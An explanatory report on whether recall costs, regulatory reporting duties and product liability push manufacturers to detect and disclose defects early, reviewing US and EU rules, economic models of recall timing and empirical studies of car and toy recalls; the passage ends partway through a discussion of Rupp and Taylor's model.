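# Do recall costs and liability make manufacturers find and disclose defects early?

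## What a firm must do when it suspects a defect, and what it costs

A product recall is a formal campaign, reported to a public authority, in which a manufacturer repairs, replaces or withdraws a product it has already sold. Manufacturers recall products because of defects, which are flaws that create an unreasonable risk of harm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates the safety of road vehicles in the United States, processed 1,073 recalls in 2024, covering more than 35 million vehicles and items of equipment, according to its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). Other US agencies handle recalls of toys, appliances and medical devices. Courts also enforce product liability, the legal duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product.

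The manufacturer is usually the first able to notice a defect, because it receives the warranty claims, complaints and lawsuits. It also pays once the defect becomes known. Legislators have therefore required manufacturers to report defects and set fines for those that don't.

### Four steps, and how a firm can be slow at each

After the first warning sign, a firm has to detect the problem, decide whether it is a safety defect, disclose it, and fix it.

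To detect a defect, a firm must connect scattered signals. A defect may first appear as a few odd warranty claims in one region, a lawsuit in another and a small design change at a supplier. If separate departments hold these records, the firm can have all the evidence for years without anybody seeing the pattern.

Someone at the firm then has to decide whether the pattern is a danger or just an annoyance. Engineers can always order another test, and they often have good reason to. A regulator can also reach that conclusion before the firm does. In August 2026, NHTSA said that some older Ford cars and SUVs pose unreasonable safety risks, as Claims Journal's *NHTSA* (2026) reported.

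Disclosure means telling the regulator and then the owners. US carmakers must mail letters to owners within 60 days of notifying NHTSA, even if they have no remedy to offer yet.

Repairs can continue long after that. For vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022, NHTSA calculates an average completion rate of 65.8 percent, measured once a recall has at least five quarters of reporting. For vehicles up to three years old, the rate is around 87 percent. Older cars change hands, their owners stop visiting franchised dealers, and recall letters go to the wrong address. NHTSA cannot make owners bring their cars in, so part of this delay is outside the manufacturer's control, though over-the-air updates (software changes sent to the product remotely) remove much of it.

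### Reporting duties in the United States

For vehicles, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) gives a firm five working days to report a defect after it "has been determined to be safety related". The firm normally makes that determination itself, although the head of NHTSA can also make it. The five-day rule sets no fixed limit on how long the firm may take to decide, but NHTSA has penalised firms for deciding late, including General Motors and Toyota. The report must cover the vehicles affected, the estimated share that actually have the defect, the plan for a remedy, and a dated chronology of the main events that led to the determination, including the warranty claims and field reports the firm received.

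For consumer products, the law requires a firm to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) "immediately" once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product contains a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. CPSC interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. A firm that is unsure whether its information is reportable may investigate first, ordinarily for no more than ten working days. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt and, as Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) stresses, even if the firm doesn't know the cause. For example, CPSC considers a garage exhaust fan defective if it fails to switch on when carbon monoxide builds up, even if nobody knows why it fails.

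The detailed rule from CPSC (2019) also treats a firm as knowing whatever it would have known "if it had exercised due care to ascertain the truth of complaints", so a firm cannot excuse a failure to report by saying it never looked into them. Information counts as the firm's once it reaches an employee able to appreciate its significance, and CPSC ordinarily allows at most five working days for it to reach the top of the firm. A firm that used all the time the rule allows would still have to report in a little over three working weeks.

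Reporting a suspected defect has fairly limited consequences for the firm. The firm need not admit that a defect exists and may expressly deny it. The agency generally keeps the report confidential unless it files a complaint, reaches a settlement, publishes a safety finding or has the firm's consent. Many reports lead to no corrective action.

Under the current rule, a medical device maker has 30 calendar days to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after receiving information, "from any source", that reasonably suggests one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The same limit applies to a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* shortens the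 limit to five working days when an event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A maker is considered aware of an event as soon as any employee is, according to *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The maker must also investigate every event. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, so the FDA can learn of a death even if the manufacturer doesn't report it.

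Of these duties, the device rule leaves a firm the least room for judgement, because it is easier to establish when a death occurred than when a firm reached a conclusion about a defect. But the rule does not require anyone to say within 30 days that the device is defective.

Carmakers must also report safety data to NHTSA when they don't suspect a defect. This duty comes from the "early warning" provisions of the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation (TREAD) Act of 2000, which NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put into effect. Manufacturers report claims and notices about deaths and injuries, along with counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports. The agency uses the data to decide whether to open an investigation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice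 and Request for Comment* (2025) estimates that about 273 manufacturers make submissions each year under the wider regulation, which also covers foreign recalls and bulletins to dealers.

Early warning reports can reach NHTSA long after a crash. Under the filing calendar in NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting*, a manufacturer that received a death claim on 1 July 2026 had until 2 December to report it. The deadline depends on when the claim arrives, not when the crash happened. NHTSA's 2025 notice discussed a fatal 2017 collision with a semitrailer that led to a lawsuit only about 27 months later. The trailer's maker does not appear to have reported the collision even then. NHTSA looked into the case because Eric Hein, a member of the public, had sent it a list of crashes. His comments also led the agency to confirm that another trailer maker had failed to file required data for several quarters.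 Most of the omissions he alleged did not hold up, often because the trailers were too old for the reporting rule to cover.

Hoorsana Damavandi and Vivek Astvansh point out in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* that NHTSA receives complaints from the public in real time, while manufacturers' figures arrive at least a quarter after the harm.

### The European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023) is the general rule for consumer products and applies except where a more specific EU law covers the same risk. National authorities enforce it, according to the European Commission's guidelines on EUR-Lex. A manufacturer must act once it "considers or has reason to believe", based on the information it has, that a product it has sold is dangerous. It must then inform authorities and consumers, and EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU* describes the web portal for doing so.

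The EU requires firms to tell consumers, among others, whereas a report to the CPSC under the American consumer rule stays mostly confidential. The EU phrase "in its possession" also looks narrower than the American test, which adds whatever a careful firm would have found out. The EU partly makes up for this by requiring manufacturers to carry out and write up an internal risk analysis before the sale, and to keep the file available to the authorities for ten years.

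### Repair, disclosure and penalty

A firm with a suspected defect faces three costs, and they do not all push the same way.

The repair cost is what the firm spends on the fix. It grows with the number of products sold, and in the car industry it may shrink as the cars age, because fewer owners of older cars bring them in. The disclosure cost is what the firm loses when the defect becomes known, through lawsuits, lost sales and a lower share price. The penalty cost is what the firm pays for having hidden the defect or reported it late, and it is the only one of the three that depends on the firm's silence.

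eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* sets the civil penalty for vehicles at $27,874 per violation, counts each vehicle as a separate violation, and caps the total for a related series at $139,356,994. A firm reaches that cap at about 5,000 vehicles. If a million cars need a $200 repair and owners bring in the average 65.8 percent of them, the repairs cost about $132 million. That is nearly as much as the maximum fine, which the firm pays only if NHTSA catches it. Criminal prosecution can add much more.

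Disclosure costs are harder to estimate. Most studies find that a firm's share price falls when it announces a recall. *Product Recall*, a review of the marketing literature by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, reports falls ranging from 0.24 percent to 17.36 percent, along with some studies that found no significant effect and one that found a rise of 6.06 percent. For a company worth $50 billion, those falls would range from $120 million to $8.7 billion. The estimates come from different industries and decades. They also combine several costs, because investors lower their valuation of the company to account for expected repairs, lawsuits and lost customers.

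Under strict liability, which applies to defective products in most US states and in the EU, the manufacturer pays for the harm however careful it was, provided the injured person proves that a defect caused the injury. In a negligence claim the injured person must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care, so what it knew, and when, becomes central evidence. An engineer's worried memo may decide a negligence case, though it adds little to a strict liability claim over a badly made part. In many US states the memo can also support punitive damages, an extra sum that punishes conscious disregard of a danger. Negligence law therefore gives a firm a reason to investigate, since a careful firm would, but also a reason to worry about what the investigation puts in writing.

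Shareholders can sue too. If the share price drops when a serious defect becomes public, investors who bought shares while the firm was concealing it may claim that the firm misled them. The longer the firm conceals the defect, the more such investors there are, so delay increases its potential liability.

### Why delay is hard to measure

The obvious measure is the time to recall, the number of days from some starting point to the recall. The best starting point would be the awareness date, when the firm first had information pointing to the defect. For vehicles, this date usually comes from the chronology that the manufacturer writes for NHTSA, so the firm dates its own knowledge and has an incentive to pick a late day. Researchers can instead start from the first owner complaint or the opening of an investigation, which the firm doesn't control. But a single complaint may not point to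 a defect, and the timing of an investigation depends on how busy the regulator is.

A more serious problem is that the data include only defects that surfaced. If a firm recalls one defect after 100 days and never reveals another, the average measured delay is 100 days. If a tougher law then forces the firm to disclose the second defect 2,000 days after learning of it, the average rises to 1,050 days, and the law appears to have made things worse.

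Most earlier research on regulators looked only at investigations that ended in a recall. Damavandi and Astvansh collected by hand the 628 investigations that NHTSA opened between January 2009 and May 2021, including those that did not lead to a recall. Their data still leave out every defect that NHTSA never investigated. The evidence is also limited geographically, as Astvansh and colleagues found no marketing study that used recall data from Europe, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

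### Careful or quiet

Legal liability could make firms more careful about defects or more reluctant to disclose them. If every injury costs a firm money, it should test more before the sale, watch its products more closely afterwards and recall early, while few people have been hurt. But injured customers can learn from a recall whom to sue, and their lawyers get a description of the defect, so the larger the likely damages, the more tempted a firm may be to wait.

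Similarly, Astvansh and colleagues write that managers under pressure from activists may recall more products voluntarily, or may freeze and suppress recalls for fear of looking incompetent and damaging their careers. They consider both responses plausible and the question under-researched. A firm may also behave differently at different steps. A carmaker afraid of large verdicts might detect possible defects sooner than its rivals but take longer to decide that they are defects.

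## Theory: when a firm gains by waiting

Economists and legal scholars have modeled how liability affects recalls, including how a recall can prompt lawsuits that nobody would otherwise have filed.

### A recall invites lawsuits

*How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) models this problem and uses two drugs as examples. Nobody had sued over Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol before Bayer withdrew it in August 2001, although the label already warned of the risk. Within a year Bayer faced close to 15,000 suits. When Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, the number of suits also went from a few to a great many, and lawyers looked for clients by mass email. A patient who has had a heart attack usually can't tell whether a pill or a bad diet caused it. A withdrawal suggests that the pill did, and jurors may treat the withdrawal as a confession.

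In his model, a firm that has been selling a product receives a private hint that the product may be harmful. The firm can keep selling the product or recall it, which in the model just means ending sales. V is the value of the further sales. The product is defective with probability q, and if it is, the average buyer suffers harm H. Without a recall, a harmed buyer has a probability p of winning compensation. The ratio of past sales to expected future sales is a, so a = 0.5 means that the firm has already sold half as many units as it still expects to sell.

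Other things can cause the same harm, and Ben-Shahar assumes that courts get the causes right on average when there is no recall. So p is also the share of the harm that the product caused, and a recall makes society better off whenever V is below pqH.

The firm does a different sum. If it keeps selling, it earns V and expects to pay pqH(1 + a) to past and future buyers. If it recalls, it earns nothing more and owes nothing to future buyers, but now every past buyer who suffered the harm sues and wins, including those whose heart attack had nothing to do with the drug. That costs aqH. The firm therefore recalls only when

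V < qH[p(1 + a) − a].

Suppose H = 100, q = 0.5, p = 0.6 and a = 0.5. A recall is best for society when V is below 30, but the firm recalls only when V is below 20. At V = 25, the firm expects to lose 20 if it keeps selling (25 in sales minus 45 in damages) and 25 if it recalls. It therefore keeps selling, even though the further sales earn 25 and cause 30 of harm. If a recall left past buyers' success rate at 60 percent, recalling would cost the firm only 15, and it would do so.

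Ben-Shahar argues that a negligence rule doesn't remove the problem, because after a recall a court is more likely to decide in hindsight that the firm was careless to sell the product at all. A prompt recall doesn't give the firm a legal defence either. According to Bexis (2024), a lawyer who blogs about drug and device litigation, American common law imposes no duty to recall without a government order, so a firm can't defend itself by showing that it fulfilled one.

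The result depends heavily on p. If every victim can see what hurt them, p is 1, the bracket equals 1 however many units the firm has sold, and the firm recalls exactly when it should. Someone hurt by a collapsing ladder, for example, knows the cause without a recall notice. Drugs with common side effects are close to the worst case, and car defects that look like driver error are similar. Ben-Shahar's evidence that recalls draw suits also comes only from these drug cases, which don't show that drug firms in general delay.

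### When higher damages help

Ben-Shahar concludes that liability is already too high and that raising it would slow recalls further. His formula supports this only in some cases. If courts multiply all awards by the same factor, whether or not there has been a recall, the firm's threshold rises by that factor too. In the example, damages of 1.5 times the harm raise the threshold from 20 to 30, the socially optimal level. Higher damages bring recalls forward as long as the bracketed term is positive.

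The bracket turns negative once past sales are large enough, which with p = 0.6 means a above 1.5. At a = 2 it is −0.2 and the threshold is −10. Since V is never negative, the firm never recalls the product, even if it is certain of the defect. Tripling the damages lowers the threshold to −30 and makes a recall even less attractive, so in this case Ben-Shahar is right that liability makes things worse.

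| Past sales (a) | Firm recalls if V is below | Damages that would raise this to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1 × H |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.5 × H |
| 1 | 10 | 3 × H |
| 1.5 | 0 | none high enough |
| 2 | −10 | none high enough |

He is also right about any increase in liability that falls only on firms that have recalled, since it makes recalling more expensive without changing the cost of waiting. Much of the dispute over whether liability speeds up recalls may arise because people have different kinds of increase in mind.

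The table also bears on an old legal disagreement about whether a firm becomes more or less willing to act the longer its product is on sale. In 1974 the California Supreme Court reasoned that the firm has more reason to act as time passes, because its potential liability keeps growing. The legal scholar James Henderson argued in 1983 that firms would become less willing. Henderson's view follows if a recall increases the number of suits, and otherwise the court's does. If Henderson is right, a firm that ignores the first warning sign will be less willing to act on the second.

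Ben-Shahar's preferred remedy is to reduce liability after a recall. If courts awarded only a fraction p of the harm once a firm had recalled, the recall in the example would cost 15 instead of 25, and the firm's threshold would return to 30. But judges can't easily estimate p. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence could avoid this problem, because it stops plaintiffs from using a later safety measure as proof that a product was defective. If the rule keeps plaintiffs' success rate at p, the firm has the right incentive. But a recall also tells people that they may have a claim. If it raised the success rate from 60 to 80 percent, the firm's threshold would be 25, still too low. Rule 407 was already in force when Baycol's users sued, so it evidently didn't prevent the surge in claims.

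Another option is to shield the firm from suits over everything it sold before the warning sign, if a federal agency had approved the product. The court would then have to decide when the firm became aware of the sign, and the firm would want that date to be as late as possible.

These remedies take money from injured people. Ben-Shahar accepts that compensation would fall by more than the harm does, but argues that the cost of late recalls ends up in prices anyway. He also distrusts the opposite approach, punitive damages for deliberate delay, because a court would have to establish what the firm knew and when. That is hard but possible. Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang (2020) recount in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* that a four-year criminal investigation found Toyota had known of its sudden-acceleration problem in 2007 and decided not to report it.

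The firm's incentive is worse under another reading of p, in which the product caused all the harm and p is low only because victims don't realise it. A recall is then socially worthwhile whenever V is below qH, which is 50 in the example, but the firm's threshold is still 20. Even complete immunity after a recall would raise it only to 45. A discount for firms that recall then isn't enough, and firms that stay silent must also face some extra cost.

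### Why the firm investigates too little

Before deciding, the firm in Ben-Shahar's model can pay for a test that shows for certain whether the product is harmful. A test is worth paying for only if the result could change what the firm does.

With the same numbers but V = 35, neither society nor the firm would want a recall without a test, since 35 is above both thresholds. If a test showed that the product was harmful, the expected harm from further sales would be 60, and a recall would save society 25. There is a 50 percent chance of that result, so the test is worth 12.5 to society. The firm would also recall after a bad result, but it would gain only 5 because of the extra suits, so the test is worth 2.5 to the firm. The firm therefore won't run a test that costs between 2.5 and 12.5, even though society would benefit from it.

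At V = 45 the firm would keep selling even if it knew the product was harmful, so it pays nothing for a test that is worth 7.5 to society. Courts have sometimes reasoned that liability for defects discovered after the sale makes firms invest more in safety research. In this model, such liability increases investment only if the firm would act on what it found.

This is a problem for any rule that applies only once the firm has reached a conclusion. The CPSC's careful-firm test handles it better in principle, but someone still has to show what a careful firm would have found.

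### Sales still to come

The firm in Ben-Shahar's model decides once, while the firm in Mao, Dong and Lee's *Before It's Too Late* (2022) chooses when to act. Sales in the later model follow a Bass diffusion curve, a standard description of new products in which sales rise as buyers influence other people, then peak and fall.

A firm will consider delaying when it notices the defect early, when publicity about the recall would hurt sales badly, and when its profit margin is high relative to the cost of a recall. Early notice encourages delay because a recall would put most of the product's sales at risk. In Ben-Shahar's model, however, early notice makes a recall easier because few past buyers can sue. Both effects could be real, and which is stronger should depend on whether the firm fears lawsuits or lost sales more. A drug company facing thousands of injury claims is closer to Ben-Shahar's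 firm, while a carmaker in the first year of a popular model is closer to the one in Mao, Dong and Lee.

The second, less obvious finding in *Before It's Too Late* is that a firm considering delay puts less effort into its investigation, and cuts the effort further when the defect seems more likely to lead to a recall. The firm gains nothing by finishing the investigation early if the likely result is a recall it doesn't want yet. Mao, Dong and Lee also tested the theory's implications on car-industry data and found support for them.

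If a fine depends only on the number of days between the end of the investigation and the recall, a firm can reduce it by prolonging the investigation. The five-day rule for vehicles has this weakness. To penalise a firm for deciding late, NHTSA has to argue that the engineers needed less time than they took.

### Public and confidential investigations

None of these models has a regulator that might find the defect independently. Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang add one, and ask whether it should tell the public what it is investigating. The US regulator, NHTSA, announces each investigation when it opens. The British regulator, the Driver & Vehicle Standards Agency, tells the public only if it concludes that there is a defect, because it believes that manufacturers cooperate more when a false alarm won't become public.

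In the model, a manufacturer receives a private and possibly wrong signal that its car may be defective. The law requires the manufacturer to report the signal. If it does, the regulator decides whether to investigate at once. If it hides the signal, complaints from drivers may still lead the regulator to open an investigation later, which may also expose the cover-up. Such an investigation is more likely when the defect is more harmful. Sales drop while an investigation is open under the American policy, but not under the British one.

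Firms report minor defects because they expect the regulator to take no action, and reporting protects them from a penalty. They report the most harmful defects because the regulator would probably find out anyway. The defects they cover up are the moderately harmful ones.

To estimate what counts as "in between", Cho and colleagues used Toyota's recalls of 2009 and 2010. They estimated the expected harm at $125 per car, from about $1 billion in likely settlements spread over 8 million cars, and the recall cost at $250 per car. With these figures, a manufacturer under the British policy covers up defects with an expected harm of up to $112 per car. Under the American policy, the limit is $227 if the manufacturer's signal is fairly unreliable and about $152 if it is more reliable (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). A manufacturer with a reliable signal would therefore report Toyota's $125 defect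 in Britain but stay silent about it in the United States.

The American figure of $227 depends on Cho and colleagues' assumption that buyers treat a defect under investigation as if it certainly existed. If buyers judged the odds correctly, cover-ups would stop at $165. So more than half of the gap between the two countries comes from buyers overreacting.

The expected penalty in the calibration is very small. Toyota paid $1.2 billion to settle the criminal charge. For a defect of that severity, the parameters imply a 25 percent chance that the regulator later investigates on its own initiative, and a 20 percent chance that this investigation exposes the concealment. The expected penalty is therefore $60 million, compared with about $2 billion for the recall. Cho and colleagues say that the 20 percent is hard to estimate, but that varying it changes the shape of their results little. The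 dollar thresholds are much less reliable than the shape.

They offer four proposals:

- The regulator could keep announcing its investigations but put more staff on the serious ones, so that each hurts sales for a shorter time.
- It could tell buyers how likely the defect is, for example with a red, orange and yellow scale.
- It could investigate in confidence only when the possible harm is large, which for the Toyota figures means above $112 per car.
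- It could keep the first phase of an American investigation, which usually takes up to four months, confidential and announce only the second.

The last two have a drawback, since people go on buying a car that the regulator already suspects. In the model, total welfare is usually higher under the British policy, but British buyers suffer more harm than American ones except where secrecy prompts a report or an investigation that would not otherwise have happened. A regulator that cared mainly about injuries might therefore prefer the American policy for some defects. But a regulator that cares more about injuries also investigates more readily, and manufacturers respond by covering up more.

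This calibration to one famous case does not test the two policies. Cho and colleagues note that the recent big cover-ups came to light in the United States and not in Britain. That fits their model, but it would also be true if American prosecutors were better at finding cover-ups.

### What the firm owes after a recall

*Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) models a firm that learns how dangerous its product is only after selling it, and can then offer to buy it back. The paper opens with the retailer Williams-Sonoma, which learned in 2000 that its small gas grills were defective. It offered nearly 1,000 customers their $200 back plus a $50 gift certificate, and recovered all but two of the grills.

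If the firm isn't liable for injuries, it does nothing. Strict liability gives it a reason to act, but too weak a one. Suppose a product will cause $100 of harm on average, and the value owners place on keeping it is spread evenly between $50 and $150. Ideally, the half of owners who value it at less than $100 would give it up. But the firm is the only buyer, and it chooses the offer that minimizes its total spending on buybacks and injuries. That offer is $75, which only a quarter of owners accept. Someone who values the product at $90 keeps it, knowing that the firm will pay for any injury.

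Such a firm also runs too few campaigns. In this example the buyback saves it $6.25 per owner, while society gains about $9.40. If tracing and contacting owners cost $8 each, the campaign would be worthwhile for society, but the firm wouldn't run it because it doesn't count the benefit to owners who get $75 for something they value at $60.

Spier and Ben-Shahar both predict too few recalls under strict liability, but they differ on how liability affects the decision to recall. In Spier's model, the firm compensates every injury whether or not it recalls, so liability can only encourage a recall. In Ben-Shahar's model, the firm avoids some claims by staying silent, so liability can also discourage a recall. Ben-Shahar's model is the better guide if silence is an effective way to avoid claims.

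Spier shows that a negligence rule can do better than strict liability. Under this rule, the firm pays for injuries only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. More than 30 states have adopted some version of this post-sale duty to warn since 1998. To apply it accurately, a court would have to know the risk, the cost of reaching owners and how much they valued the product, which Spier calls "heroic assumptions". The rule also reduces investment in safety before the sale, because buyers who expect a later warning will pay less for a safe design. In her model the duty to warn is still the best rule overall.

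In *Product Recall and Liability*, Hua (2011) studies what a firm should owe to people who ignore a recall. If the firm stays liable to them, a recall does little to reduce its exposure, and it may recall too rarely or pay owners too little for the trouble of returning the product. Ending its liability after a recall would reduce its exposure, but owners who lose their right to compensation are more likely to return the product, which raises the firm's repair costs. On a million cars with a $200 repair, raising the response from 65.8 percent to 90 percent would add about $48 million. Hua finds that ending liability may or may not produce more recalls, and also examines ending only part of it.

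These results are theoretical, and a shortage of recalls wouldn't show which model was right. For instance, *Do multinationals discriminate?* (Geng and Shi, 2024) uses text analysis to document too few car recalls in China, but weak regulation could explain that too.

### A duty to tell, and a reason not to know

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) points out that requiring firms to disclose what they know about product risks can lead them to learn less. If firms already have the information, a duty to disclose it is clearly better for consumers. But firms have to pay to get it, and they will look harder for it if they may keep quiet about bad results. The loss of information under a mandatory rule can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure the better rule.

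This holds when firms have no liability or are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, Polinsky and Shavell find that the two rules have the same effect, because consumers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk. Full compensation is a strong assumption, because a settlement can't compensate a person who dies in a crash, and many injured people never claim.

The model covers what firms learn before a sale. It applies less well once customers are using a product, because complaints and warranty claims then arrive whether or not the firm wants them. The worry that firms will avoid looking is strongest for deliberate tests that would turn a vague suspicion into knowledge. Polinsky and Shavell argue against a duty to disclose without a duty to investigate. A firm that must also investigate, as medical device makers must when they learn of an event, can't as easily avoid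 disclosure by staying ignorant.

Heavier damages for silence have also been controversial in securities law, where the victims are shareholders. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Damages and Materiality*, describe an earlier result by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, in which raising those damages makes managers disclose less. Investors who expect compensation worry less about what a silent firm might be hiding, which keeps its share price higher and makes silence more attractive. In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's own model, managers receive news at random times between mandatory reports, and sufficiently high damages can lead them to switch to disclosing everything. Neither result is about recalls, but shareholders do sue over hidden defects, and whether higher damages increase or reduce disclosure appears to depend on details of timing.

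### Taxing recalls

Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, models a firm whose customers can't see how much effort it puts into quality. Customers take a defect as a sign of low effort, so after a recall the firm's prices and value fall, then recover gradually until the next one. The hope of keeping a good reputation makes the firm careful, but not careful enough, so Jovanovic proposes a tax on each recall.

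He fitted the model to 48,000 observations from US vehicle recalls between 1978 and 2007, together with published estimates of how share prices react. He estimates that reputation accounts for 8.3 percent of firm value and that welfare is only 26 percent of what it could be. His remedy combines the tax with a regular subsidy, so that a careful firm does not lose money on average. The tax would have to be 55 to 60 percent of average firm value for each recall, and the subsidy would be 1 to 2 percent of firm value per year. Depending on how strongly share prices react, the yearly recall rate would fall from about 15 percent to under 2 percent, or from about 17 percent to a little over 3 percent.

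This works because the model assumes that every defect leads to a recall. Firms choose how careful to be but cannot hide a defect. Without that assumption, the tax becomes a tax on disclosure. A company worth $50 billion would owe roughly $28 billion to $30 billion for reporting a problem, so very few would report one. Jovanovic cites GM's $900 million penalty over its ignition switches as a sign that something like his policy already exists. But GM paid that penalty for concealing the defect, whereas his tax applies to recalls. The estimates of recall rates and reputation use real data, but the effect of the tax is a calculation that also depends on convenient assumptions about demand and the cost of effort.

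Even so, the tax separates making defects expensive, which encourages firms to build safer products, from making recalls expensive, which does so only if firms can't avoid recalls.

### Reporting, fixing silently or waiting

In the models above, a firm mostly chooses between acting openly and doing nothing. A firm may also fix the defect without telling anyone. The comparison below of all three options was built for this report and does not come from the literature. Its numbers are illustrative.

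Let R be the repair cost, D the disclosure cost and F the penalty for concealment. Let h be the further liability that builds up while the defect stays in use. The chance that someone discovers the concealment is s after a silent fix and w after waiting. The expected costs are then:

- reporting: R + D
- a silent fix: R + s(D + F)
- waiting: h + w(R + D + F)

The firm pays the repair cost R whether it reports the defect or fixes it silently, so R doesn't affect the choice between the two. Reporting is cheaper than a silent fix only if s is greater than D/(D + F). R does affect the choice between fixing and waiting, because a firm that waits pays it only if someone finds out.

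Suppose, in millions of dollars, that R = 100, D = 500, F = 400, h = 50, s = 0.1 and w = 0.3. The ratio of R to D follows Jovanovic's main calibration, in which a recall reduces a firm's value by six times the recall's direct cost. The penalty F lies between the civil maximum for vehicles, about $139 million, and the sums that GM and Toyota paid to settle criminal charges. The values of h, s and w are guesses.

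| Case | Report | Silent fix | Wait | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive repair (R = 600) | 1,100 | 690 | 500 | wait |
| Starting values (R = 100) | 600 | 190 | 350 | silent fix |
| Penalty raised to 5,000 | 600 | 650 | 1,730 | report |
| Silent fixes easier to discover (s = 0.6) | 600 | 640 | 350 | wait |
| Both kinds of concealment easier to discover (s = w = 0.6) | 600 | 640 | 650 | report |
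| Disclosure cost cut to 40 | 140 | 144 | 212 | report |

A cheaper repair, such as a remote software update, leads the firm to fix a defect instead of waiting, which benefits the product's users, but it gives the firm no more reason to report the defect. If the firm doesn't report it, the regulator doesn't learn that it existed, and people already injured don't learn what caused their injuries.

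Raising the penalty leads the firm to report the defect, but with a 10 percent chance of discovery the penalty has to exceed $4.5 billion, nearly four times what Toyota paid. Better detection can also lead to reporting at the original penalty, provided that it covers both kinds of concealment. If regulators only got better at spotting silent fixes, the firm in the fourth row would go back to leaving the defect in place. Cutting the disclosure cost also leads to reporting, though part of that cost is compensation owed to injured people.

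The comparison rests on strong assumptions. A firm that reports promptly pays no penalty, a silent fix works as well as an open one, the firm weighs a small chance of a huge loss at its expected value, and disclosure costs the same whether the firm volunteers the defect or someone exposes it. If customers punish a cover-up more than an honest recall, F should include the difference. In Cho and colleagues' model, such a reaction reduces cover-ups. Executives who fear prison would be more cautious than the table suggests, and managers who expect to leave before anyone finds out would be less cautious.

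Researchers can estimate R and D from company accounts and share prices, and the largest penalties are public. The chances of discovery are much harder to estimate, because when a silent fix succeeds, there is no recall to count.

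## Statistical studies of when firms recall

Most statistical studies of recall timing use American car recalls, because NHTSA publishes a record of each one. Researchers match those records with complaints, share prices and news reports. They can't see how likely a firm thought it was to get caught, so the studies cover repair and disclosure costs better than they cover penalties.

### How many days firms take

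In *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) built a data set from the written accounts of 2,120 recalls that 27 carmakers began in the United States between 2009 and 2018. For each recall, they noted when the firm became aware of the defect, when it decided on the recall, the date of every event in between, and whether a supplier was involved. NHTSA already had these accounts, but a senior leader in its recall division told Astvansh and colleagues that the agency didn't have the information in a form it could analyse and would be interested in using their data set.

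Carmakers take an average of 465 days to recall vehicles after becoming aware of a defect, and health care manufacturers take 136 days, according to *Journalists and social media users are key drivers behind product recall decisions* (Astvansh, 2024).

The 465-day average may be too low, since firms themselves report when they became aware of a defect, but a few very slow recalls can also raise an average well above the typical delay. If nine recalls take 200 days each and a tenth takes 2,850, the average is 465 days, although nine of the ten took less than half that long. The average also combines time engineers spend trying to reproduce a fault with time managers spend waiting in the hope that it will go away.

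Manpreet Hora, Hari Bapuji and Aleda Roth studied 528 American toy recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008. Their 2011 study, summarized in strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, measured the time from a toy's first sale to its recall. Firms that recalled a toy before it had hurt anyone or damaged anything took about 750 days, while firms that waited for an injury or damage took about 150 days fewer.

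| Product | Clock starts at | Average days to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | firm's awareness | 465 |
| Health care products | firm's awareness | 136 |
| Toys, before any harm | first sale | about 750 |
| Toys, after harm | first sale | about 600 |

Hora and colleagues suggest that toy firms delay preventive recalls to protect their market value, since investors often read such a recall as an admission of guilt. Their data can't establish this, because the time to recall they measure includes the months when nobody knew about the defect, and a defect that hasn't hurt anyone is harder to notice. Even a firm that never looks for problems will quickly recall a toy that injures children in its first weeks on sale.

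The study's other results are ambiguous in the same way. Toys with design flaws, which made up 76 percent of the recalls, took about 130 days longer to recall than toys with manufacturing faults. A firm may be slower to admit that its own design is wrong, and a design recall may show competitors how the toy works. But lead paint, a manufacturing fault, is also easier to trace than a bad design because it usually comes from one supplier and turns up at several firms. Retailers and distributors recalled toys faster than toy companies. Retailers hear from customers first, but they also have less to lose because they didn't design the toy.

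### Repair cost

In 2016, US recalls covered 50.5 million vehicles and cost the car industry almost $22.1 billion, or about $440 per vehicle, according to trade press figures cited in Singh's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect* (2021).

*Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares* (Rupp and Taylor, 2002) is the main study of how repair costs affect recalls. It examined whether the maker or NHTSA started each recall by the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998. Makers were more likely to start the inexpensive recalls. NHTSA tended to start recalls that were larger and less hazardous, involved older models, and fell on financially weak firms.

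The model behind the study, which Rupp and Taylor, in *Supplemental Materials for "Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares"*, set out in full, explains most of this pattern. In the model, a firm pays for every injury its cars cause, as long as it is still in business. If it recalls a model, it pays to repair the cars that owners bring in, and it owes nothing to owners who ignore the letter. It therefore recalls when

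r × G ≤ q × p × k,

where r is the cost of one repair, G the share of owners who respond, q the chance that the firm stays solvent, p the chance that a car will fail, and k the harm from a failure.

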